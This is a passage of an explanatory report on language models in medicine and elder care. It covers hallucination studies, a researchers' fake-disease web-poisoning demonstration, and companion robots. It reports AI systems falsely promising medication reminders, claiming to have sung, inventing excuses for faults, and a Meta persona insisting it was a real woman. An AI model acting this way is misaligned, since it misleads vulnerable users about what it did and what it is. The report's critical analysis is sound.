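$$\text{affix score}=\frac{p_{\text{dimicillin}}-p_{\text{dimiglimto}}}{p_{\text{ampicillin}}-p_{\text{dimiglimto}}}$$

averaged over ten sets of invented names. If the three probabilities were 0.7 for dimicillin, 0.1 for dimiglimto and 0.9 for ampicillin, the score would be 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Three-quarters of the model's apparent knowledge of ampicillin would then come from its last six letters.

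The open model Qwen2.5-7B relied mainly on the ending of the drug's name for 206 of 653 real drugs, and on the whole name for 157. In both groups, it gave the correct definition the highest probability about 93 per cent of the time. A correct answer about what a drug is therefore doesn't show that the model has learned anything about that particular drug. This matters when a patient asks about a dose or an interaction, because drugs with the same ending can differ in both. Mo and colleagues found that models sometimes attribute one drug's properties to another.

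Counting every unsupported statement can exaggerate the danger. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, asked five models, without search, 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which mentioned something that does not exist. Of the 500 replies, 89.8 per cent contained at least one unsupported element, but only 13 per cent contained one that could change a patient's treatment. Most of the other unsupported elements were problems such as references the researchers could not verify.

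The 13 per cent figure depends on the researchers' own classification. Their rules largely confined serious errors to the questions about nonexistent things, and if all 65 serious replies came from those questions, the rate there was 29 per cent. The same questions tended to produce serious errors in all five models. This overlap is partly a result of how the researchers classified the inventions, but it is another reason not to rely on a second chatbot to check the first.

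A model can also pick up a falsehood from the web rather than from the user's question. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team put two blog posts and two research papers online about "bixonimania", an eye condition they had made up. One paper stated that it was entirely invented, and the acknowledgements thanked someone at the Starship Enterprise. By April, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Copilot was calling it a "relatively rare condition" and Gemini attributed it to blue light. Some of these replies went to people who had asked only about discoloured eyelids. Other scientists cited the papers, apparently without reading them.

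That demonstration included only a handful of replies, so it doesn't provide an error rate. It does show how little text can establish a false claim about a rarely discussed subject. The team's four pages were the only ones about bixonimania, so nothing contradicted them. Millions of accurate pages would have contradicted a false claim about asthma.

### Whether readers notice

In *MEDHALU*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can spot false medical answers. They took 2,077 health questions from patients and medical experts and had GPT-3.5 write a deliberately false answer to about three-quarters of them. One false answer gave cold air and too much dairy as the main causes of pneumonia. Because the errors were deliberate, the benchmark does not show how often chatbots normally give false answers.

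Thirty laypeople and 30 people with a degree in health or medicine judged 500 of the answers, and three people from each group read each one. Accuracy is misleading here because a reader who called every answer false would be right about 74 per cent of the time. The researchers mainly used macro-F1, which is the average of two scores, one for detecting false answers and one for recognizing true ones. Calling every answer false scores about 0.43 on this measure, and perfect judgment scores 1.

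| Source of the questions | Laypeople | Medical group | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by experts from health articles | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Sent by the public to the US National Library of Medicine | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Asked by the public about medicines | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

Laypeople did worst on the questions sent to the library, barely beating someone who trusted nothing. These questions were much longer than the others and full of personal circumstances, as most people's real questions are. One came from an airport worker who wanted to know when it would be safe to return to work after shingles. The medical group struggled with these questions too. Its members looked things up on sites such as the NHS's, so part of their advantage over laypeople came from knowing where to check.

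Some of the figures in Agarwal and colleagues' paper are inconsistent. It reports almost perfect agreement between the medical group and the intended labels, yet the group was only 59 per cent accurate on the library questions. The gap between laypeople and the medical group is more trustworthy than the exact scores because it appears in all three sets.

### Rare diseases

Models usually do worse on rare topics, which include rare diseases. But a disease that few patients have can still appear often in text, because doctors write case reports about unusual illnesses and textbooks give them whole chapters.

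The results of *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, fit this explanation. Students with access to a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without. The difference was largest for granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, which 85.3 per cent of students with the model identified, compared with none of the others. The students worked from prepared cases in which somebody had already chosen the relevant findings, whereas a patient with the same disease might mention only a blocked nose and tiredness.

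A chatbot may help such a patient most by suggesting a possibility that a busy doctor would not think of. The suggestion is risky if the patient treats it as a diagnosis. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, a test that detects every case and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of healthy people would still produce about 100 false positives for each true one, so about 99 per cent of its positive results would be wrong. A chatbot that names a rare disease on the basis of a few common symptoms is much less precise than that test.

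### A case of bromide poisoning

In 2025, doctors in Seattle reported that a 60-year-old man had come to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and, after consulting ChatGPT, had replaced it in his diet with sodium bromide for three months. Too much bromide can cause paranoia and hallucinations, and he spent three weeks in hospital.

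The doctors did not have his conversation with ChatGPT, so nobody outside it can establish what answer he received, whether he had mentioned food, or whether he ignored a warning. When the doctors themselves asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the reply could have been chemically correct and still have contributed to the poisoning. A pharmacist would probably have asked what the man wanted it for. One case can't show how common such harm is. Most people who follow bad advice recover or never connect the advice with what happened. Case reports also seldom include people whom a chatbot correctly sent to hospital.

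### Where AI support has helped

Models have improved on tests that resemble conversations. OpenAI's HealthBench, from May 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, and a language model scores the replies against criteria that doctors wrote for each conversation. GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford experiment, scored 32 per cent, and the newer o3 scored 60 per cent. On a harder subset, o3 scored about 32 per cent and gpt-5-thinking about 46 per cent. Models earn credit for asking about missing details and recognising emergencies, which licensing exams do not test. However, the user's side of each conversation is fixed, so a high score cannot show that real people would supply the missing details or act on the reply.

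The most encouraging field evidence comes from Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. In a 2025 study with OpenAI, covering 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, some clinicians had an assistant based on GPT-4o that reviewed their notes during the visit and alerted them to possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the assistant made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients did not report significantly better recoveries, and OpenAI had an interest in the result. Even so, clinicians appeared to benefit from the same family of models that failed to help the public in Oxford's scenarios.

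The difference comes from the model's circumstances, not its knowledge. In Nairobi, it received notes from a clinician who had questioned and examined the patient. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes research at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, in which most models became more accurate when they also had laboratory results and imaging. In Nairobi, a trained reader could also recognise a poor suggestion, and decided on any treatment that followed from the model's reply.

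| Setting | Who collects the facts | Who judges the reply | What comes before treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford experiment | The user | The user | The user's own decision |
| SymptomAI | The model, by asking the user | The user | The user's own decision |
| Nairobi clinics | A clinician, with the patient present | The clinician | The clinician's decision |

Medical training alone is not enough for clinicians to work well with AI. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it. Clinicians lose the benefit of AI when they overrule its correct suggestions, but accepting every suggestion would leave its errors unchecked. The Nairobi assistant partly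 avoided this difficulty by commenting on decisions clinicians had already made and interrupting only when it flagged a serious problem.

Patients can get some of the same protection by using a chatbot to prepare for an appointment rather than to replace it. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial, offered to 5,960 US adults, that compared an ordinary chatbot with two structured ones that led people through preparing for a visit. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to each patient's situation, and rated all three chatbots similarly highly for safety. People who used the structured chatbots were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. The trial surveyed them immediately after the chat, so it can't show whether their appointments went better. But the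 model doesn't need to be as accurate for this use, because a patient who arrives with a wrong idea and a complete list of symptoms still gets an examination before anyone prescribes a treatment.

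## Companions and care robots for older people

Companion robots talk directly with older people, at home or in care homes, to provide company and help with small tasks. In a clinic, by contrast, a trained person usually reads a model's reply before anyone acts on it. Companion robots used to follow fixed rules, which kept conversations narrow but predictable. Newer ones such as Navel and ElliQ 3 use language models, so people can talk with them about almost anything, including subjects the robot has no information about.

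### Twenty-eight conversations in Stockholm

*Between reality and delusion* (Irfan, Kuoppamäki and colleagues, 2025) reports conversations between a robot and 28 Swedish speakers aged 66 to 86. Each person talked with the robot for about seven minutes on any topic they liked. The robot was a Furhat, a mechanical head with a face projected onto it from inside. Software turned the person's speech into text, GPT-3.5 produced a reply, and a synthetic voice read it aloud. The model's input described the robot as a friendly companion called Linda and gave the date, time and city, but included nothing about the weather, the buses or the evening's television.

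The conversations took place in March 2023 with a model whose training text ended in June 2021, so the error rates don't describe robots on sale in late 2026.

The robot made hallucinated or outdated statements in 11 of the 28 conversations, up to three times in one of them. These were about topics such as a restaurant, a bus timetable, an opera and the robot's own abilities. The robot called the weather sunny during a snowstorm. It also gave one person false information about when a television series was made, and that person began to doubt what they knew.

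This problem did not appear in an earlier round with six people, because none of them asked the robot for practical help. In the later round, about a fifth of the topics were requests for information, advice or action. People who only chat with a robot may therefore see few of its factual errors until they start to depend on it.

Participants gave a median rating of 3 out of 5 when asked whether they could trust Linda, and 61 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed. Half thought it answered correctly. Irfan and colleagues attribute the neutral ratings to the robot's false statements, but they had no comparison group whose robot made none. Most participants had also never used a robot before, and seven minutes with Linda gave them little basis for trust or distrust.

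The count of 11 depends on one researcher's judgment. A second person also classified the problems in the recordings, but the two agreed poorly, scoring 0.17 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. That score covers 14 kinds of problem, including interruptions and crashes, so it doesn't show how much they disagreed about false statements.

### Reminders that nobody had set

Ranisch and Haltaufderheide (2024), in *Rapid Integration of LLMs in Healthcare Raises Ethical Concerns*, tested an app that care homes could already buy for Pepper, a humanoid robot. The developer advertised it as a way to relieve nursing staff. The app offered exercises, games and conversation using ChatGPT, but it could not set reminders.

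Four testers spoke to the robot in German. In some conversations, they asked directly for a medication reminder, using one of five wordings. In others, they followed a flow chart, starting with a question such as "Who are you?" and asking for more detail whenever the robot mentioned a relevant function. In the rest, they talked freely, playing a care-home resident. Whenever the robot offered a reminder, they asked for one in two hours.

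| Type of conversation | Attempts | Completed | Robot confirmed a medication reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 170 | 154 | 154 |
| Guided by the flow chart | 30 | 28 | 28 |
| Free | 40 | 36 | 28 |

Crashes and speech recognition failures ended the other attempts. The robot brought up medication before the tester did in 26 of the guided conversations, but in only three of the free ones. In all 28 free conversations where it confirmed a reminder, it also agreed to remind the resident to take ibuprofen together with torasemide, a prescribed diuretic. It gave no warning, though the two drugs are known to interact.

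The 154 confirmations are weaker evidence than 154 independent ones would be. The testers cleared the conversation when they changed the wording or an attempt failed, but not after each completed request. If the app kept earlier exchanges in the model's input, one false confirmation could have made the next more likely. They cleared it every time for the guided and free conversations, and the robot still confirmed a reminder in 56 of those 64.

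Before testing the robot, Ranisch and Haltaufderheide had tried similar requests on ChatGPT itself in August 2024. Every model they tried declined in English but agreed in German, and a few trials in French, Spanish and Mandarin gave similar results. The trials don't establish why, though developers may have trained and tested this kind of refusal mainly in English. Models aren't always more cautious in English. In the tests on facts about Arab culture, they answered "I don't know" more often in Arabic.

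Within days, the paid version of ChatGPT stopped making the false promise in German. After OpenAI introduced a memory function, the promise returned in some of the researchers' accounts, but only in languages other than English. A care home that had tested ChatGPT in English, or while the promise was absent, could have concluded that it was safe.

### False claims about the world and about the machine

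Ranisch and Haltaufderheide use the philosopher John Danaher's distinction between two kinds of deception, which they apply to misleading output whether or not anyone intended to deceive. In "external state deception", a system gives a false impression of the world, as when the Stockholm robot said it was sunny during a snowstorm. In "superficial state deception", a system suggests that it has an ability or feeling that it lacks, as when it promises a reminder it can't give or says "I understand how you feel".

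The distinction is useful because the two kinds of falsehood need different remedies. Facts about the world are countless and keep changing, so a robot needs a current source for them. A product has only a few functions, and its developer already knows them, including whether it can set reminders. The developer can therefore find false claims about abilities much more easily before the product goes on sale, and has less excuse for missing them.

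When one participant asked the Stockholm robot to sing, it read out the lyrics of an English song in a Swedish accent. The participant objected, "You didn't sing, you talked," and the robot replied that it had sung. GPT-3.5 had produced the lyrics, but its input included no information about how the synthetic voice had delivered them. General assistants have also claimed to have completed actions on similarly little evidence.

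Sometimes GPT-3.5 returned an empty reply, and the robot stayed silent. When people remarked on this, the model generated excuses, such as that the robot had been looking for weather information, although it could not look anything up. Irfan and colleagues describe these replies as good repairs, and the excuses did keep the conversation going. But they also misled people about a technical fault, and a person who believed the weather excuse might reasonably have trusted the robot's next weather report.

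Some claims of this kind come from design choices. Irfan and colleagues decided against using ChatGPT partly because its replies typically began with a statement that it had no preferences or feelings, which they thought unnatural in a companion. They told their model to talk about Linda's "own experiences" as a friend would. Their instructions also described Linda as a robot, and they say they did not want anyone to think it was human. They cite evidence that small talk makes people accept and trust a robot more. Small talk helps an older person who wants company, but the added trust may also lead them to believe a bus time the model has made up.

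### The man who set out to meet a chatbot

In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta’s flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* described a death that followed a false claim of this kind. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey, had suffered a stroke nearly ten years earlier, and his family said he was in a diminished state. He had recently got lost on a walk, according to The Independent's *Cognitively impaired man traveled to NYC to meet Facebook chatbot*.

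He had been exchanging romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", an AI persona that looked like a young woman. Meta, Facebook's owner, had developed the original version with the celebrity Kendall Jenner. The chatbot repeatedly told him that it was a real woman, invited him to its New York apartment and gave him an address.

In March 2025, an elderly man packed a bag and hurried out in the dark to catch a train. He fell near a car park at Rutgers University, injured his head and neck, and died three days later, according to The Daily Beast's *Elderly man dies after being lured to meeting*.

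Meta declined to comment on the circumstances. According to IBTimes UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?*, a spokesperson said that the persona "is not Kendall Jenner and does not purport to be Kendall Jenner". That statement doesn't address the more important claim that the persona was a real person.

The fall was an accident, and a single case can't show how often chatbots mislead people like this. But the messages survive, so what the chatbot wrote is better documented than in the bromide case. Better knowledge of the world would not have prevented this failure, because Meta knew that the persona was not a woman in New York. A fixed rule could have made the chatbot identify itself as software whenever someone asked if it was real. Instead, Reuters reports, Meta's guidelines had allowed its chatbots to make things up.

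Wongbandue's wife was alarmed when he started packing. She asked whom he was visiting and feared that somebody meant to rob him. His daughter also pleaded with him to stay. But he had talked with the chatbot on his own account, and his daughter discovered the conversation only later, so his family could not challenge the chatbot's claims at the time.

### Why errors are harder to catch in care

Much of the conversation in a home or care home is about local and personal matters, such as when the bus leaves, whether a daughter is visiting today, or whether somebody has taken a tablet. A robot could get some of these facts from a timetable or a family calendar, but for many others it relies on what the person says.

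Dementia makes a person's own account less reliable. They may sincerely tell the robot that they took their tablet at eight when they took it yesterday, or not at all. They may also be unable to check the robot's answer against their own memory, or to remember that it was wrong last week, which makes it hard to learn when to trust it. *Large Language Models in Alzheimer's Care* (2026), a review, says that people with Alzheimer's disease can be more suggestible and that their awareness of their own condition can vary. It treats chatbots that talk directly with patients as an area for high caution. The person in Stockholm who came to doubt their own knowledge was a healthy volunteer, and someone with dementia may be more vulnerable to this.

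A false promise also does harm by replacing something that worked. A woman with a note on her fridge might remember her tablet on 27 days out of 30, but on only 15 without the note. If she throws the note away because a robot has promised to remind her, and it doesn't, she would miss 12 more doses a month. A neighbour who never believed the same promise and kept her note would miss no extra doses.

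Speech recognition adds errors before the model even produces a reply. Researchers usually measure them by the word error rate,

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

where $S$ is the number of words the software replaced with others, $D$ the number it left out, $I$ the number it added and $N$ the number the person spoke. The average in Stockholm was 0.348, or about 35 errors for every 100 words. This somewhat exaggerates the software's mistakes, because some people spoke while the robot was not listening.

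One man asked the robot for a fairy tale and wanted to know how the dragon talked to the animals. The software turned his question into something like "Have you talked to the dragon the great?", and the robot replied that it had unfortunately never had the chance to meet him. This is harmless in a fairy tale, but the same kind of error could change the name of a medicine or the time of a dose.

Misheard speech noticeably disrupted only four of the 28 conversations. When the recording caught only part of a long answer, GPT-3.5 could still reply sensibly to the part it received. This kept the conversation fluent but gave the speaker no reason to repeat what the robot had missed.

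Older people often pause for a long time when they speak, which makes this worse. In the earlier round, the robot stopped listening after 1.2 seconds of silence and interrupted people an average of 14 times per conversation. The researchers lengthened the wait to 1.8 seconds, added a red light that showed when the robot was not listening, and changed the language from English to Swedish. Interruptions fell to about three per conversation, though the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

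Participants in Stockholm could also turn to a researcher when something went wrong. When the robot fell silent, for example, staff explained that it had not heard them and asked them to repeat themselves. Only five of the 28 participants lived alone, and 22 lived with a partner. Companion robots are intended mainly for lonely people, who are less likely to have someone nearby to point out, for example, that it is snowing.

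### Loneliness and newer companions

Irfan and colleagues cite a 2021 review of studies in which companion robots reduced loneliness and social isolation. Those studies came before the current language models, so the benefit doesn't seem to require open-ended conversation. It may come partly from routine, play or having something that responds.

There is less evidence that language models add to this benefit. Participants in Stockholm gave a median rating of 4 out of 5 for how much fun it was to talk with Linda, 3 for whether it could help them feel less lonely, and 2 for whether they would like it at home. In a 2023 study that Irfan and colleagues describe, seven older adults talked with a robot based on GPT-3. Most enjoyed it, but three did not want one in their homes. Enjoying a first conversation is weak evidence that a robot would reduce loneliness over several months.

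More recent studies have mainly tried to make the robots easier to use. *Focus group-led refinement of an LLM-enabled companion robot for older people* describes two rounds of work on a tabletop robot that used GPT-4o, including changes to its speech recognition and turn-taking signals. In 2025, Blavette reported on a social robot in a Paris geriatric hospital. The robot's developers had added a language model. Interactions succeeded more often in the second wave of testing, and people rated the experience better, but other changes between the waves may have contributed to these improvements.

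*Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people* (Satake, 2026) examined whether older people found such a companion acceptable, by putting a robot into people's homes and holding focus groups in Britain and Japan. It did not set out to measure whether the robot made them less lonely. To establish that, researchers would need to follow people for months and compare the robot with some other form of regular attention.

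The Alzheimer's review suggests that language models may be useful in the early stages of dementia for companionship and reminiscence, in which people talk about their past. One system it describes bases these conversations on the person's life history and preferences. This is a relatively good use for a language model, because the person supplies most of the facts and a vague question such as "What was the house like?" can't be false. The system shows that such conversations are feasible, but not that they help. A model could still cause distress by inventing a detail about a dead husband.

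### Tools for family carers

Someone caring for a person with dementia can compare a chatbot's answer with what they see, or phone a nurse. Tools for carers are therefore safer than chatbots for the person with dementia, though a tired carer may not check. The Alzheimer's review cites a study in which carers found ChatGPT more helpful for general questions about dementia than for specialised clinical ones.

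One proposed improvement is to have the model answer from a curated collection of documents. *A Reliable and Accessible Caregiving Language Model (CaLM) to Support Tools* (Parmanto, 2024) describes such a system for carers of people with dementia. For each question, software retrieves the three most relevant passages from 8,568 documents and passes them to a small version of Llama 2, which the developers had trained further on 415 questions and answers. The system can run on a laptop, so families need not send their questions to an outside server.

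CaLM gave references for all 66 test questions, and 80 per cent were correct. GPT-3.5, with the same documents, gave references for 46 questions, and its figure for correct references was 62 per cent. These percentages appear to be shares of all 66 answers. If so, GPT-3.5's references were correct in about 41 of the 46 answers that had any, or 89 per cent. CaLM gave more correct references overall, but a carer would have more reason to doubt a reference from CaLM than one from GPT-3.5.

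The test also favoured CaLM, because the developers had produced its training questions and the test questions in the same way. They scored the answers mainly by how closely the wording matched a reference answer, and no carers took part. The collection is less selective than "curated" suggests, because nearly half of the documents came from an online discussion forum, although these were short and made up only 2 per cent of the passages. Forum posts can contain excellent practical advice, but what worked for one carer can be wrong for another family.

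Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Informal Caregivers of Persons With Early-Stage Dementia by Large Language Models*, tested a simpler method with GPT-4o. They wrote prompts based on 90 questions and answers from outreach workers and a nurse practitioner. Twelve experts, including two family carers, then compared the replies GPT-4o gave to 32 new questions when it had this material and when it did not. They rated the replies that used it as more relevant and easier to act on. One expert pointed out that these replies included phone numbers and web links.

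The added material made the answers more useful, but ratings for accuracy, safety and trustworthiness did not differ significantly. The paper also reports that satisfaction improved, but the average it gives is lower with the material (4.58 out of 7) than without it (5.44), so that result is unreliable until the discrepancy is explained.

Document collections can help answer questions that many families share, such as how to respond when a parent with dementia refuses to wash, but not whether a particular parent ate lunch. They also create a security risk when a tool accepts outside text. The Alzheimer's review warns about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or message to make a model give unsafe advice.

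### Putting promises under the control of ordinary software

Ranisch and Haltaufderheide point out that existing rule-based systems could easily have handled medication reminders. A language model can still help by working out what the person wants, as long as it doesn't decide whether the reminder exists. A safer design could work like this:

1. The model extracts the medicine and the time from the person's request.
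2. Ordinary software compares them with a list that a nurse or family carer has approved.
3. The robot reads the details back, so that somebody can catch a misheard word.
4. As with a prescription request, the robot announces that the reminder is set only after a scheduling program has confirmed it.
5. If the person doesn't respond when the reminder is due, the software alerts a carer.

The approved list protects someone from a request like the one for ibuprofen and torasemide, provided that whoever approves it checks for interactions. Reading the details back helps less if the person has forgotten the right time, which is why the Alzheimer's review recommends that carers supervise reminders, especially as the disease progresses. A reminder doesn't prove that anyone swallowed the tablet, and a dispenser with a sensor can record only that somebody took the tablet out.

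An app with no scheduling program needs a different rule, such as a fixed reply that it can't set reminders and that the resident should ask a member of staff. The developer also has to check the model's replies and block any promises before the robot speaks, because the Pepper robot often offered to set reminders before anyone asked.

The same method would have helped with the song. If the speech software had reported that it could only read text aloud, the model could have offered to recite the lyrics. For the weather, the robot needed a current weather report in its input, in addition to the date and city it already had.

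A stricter option is to let ordinary software control most of the conversation. *Questionnaire-driven Dialogue* (Baghdasaryan, 2024), a student thesis, describes a program that asks older people five fixed questions about their health. GPT-3.5 makes small talk between the questions and scores each of the first four answers. The thesis reports fewer hallucinations, but it is a small project with an old model. The model also still has to interpret the answers. If a man says he manages the stairs when his son is there, a wrong score could hide that he can't manage them alone.

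### Medical-device rules

Some researchers argue that language models used in health care should need approval as medical devices. Developers would then have to produce evidence before selling them, and a competent test would be likely to catch a false claim as consistent as Pepper's. But Ranisch and Haltaufderheide acknowledge that the argument may not apply to systems that only give medication reminders. A companion sold for conversation and games could fit the usual idea of a medical device even less, although residents will probably ask it about their health.

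Approval also works best for products that stay the same. ChatGPT's answers about reminders changed within days, and they differed between languages. An app that relies on another company's model could pass a test in August and behave differently in September, even if its developer hadn't changed any code.

Regulators or care homes could ask for a narrower test, whether or not the product counts as a medical device. The developer would list what the product can do, then have testers ask for things not on the list, in every language the product is sold in. The developer would repeat the test whenever the underlying model changed. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide exposed the false reminders with four testers and 240 attempted conversations, a small effort for a company that sells robots to care homes.
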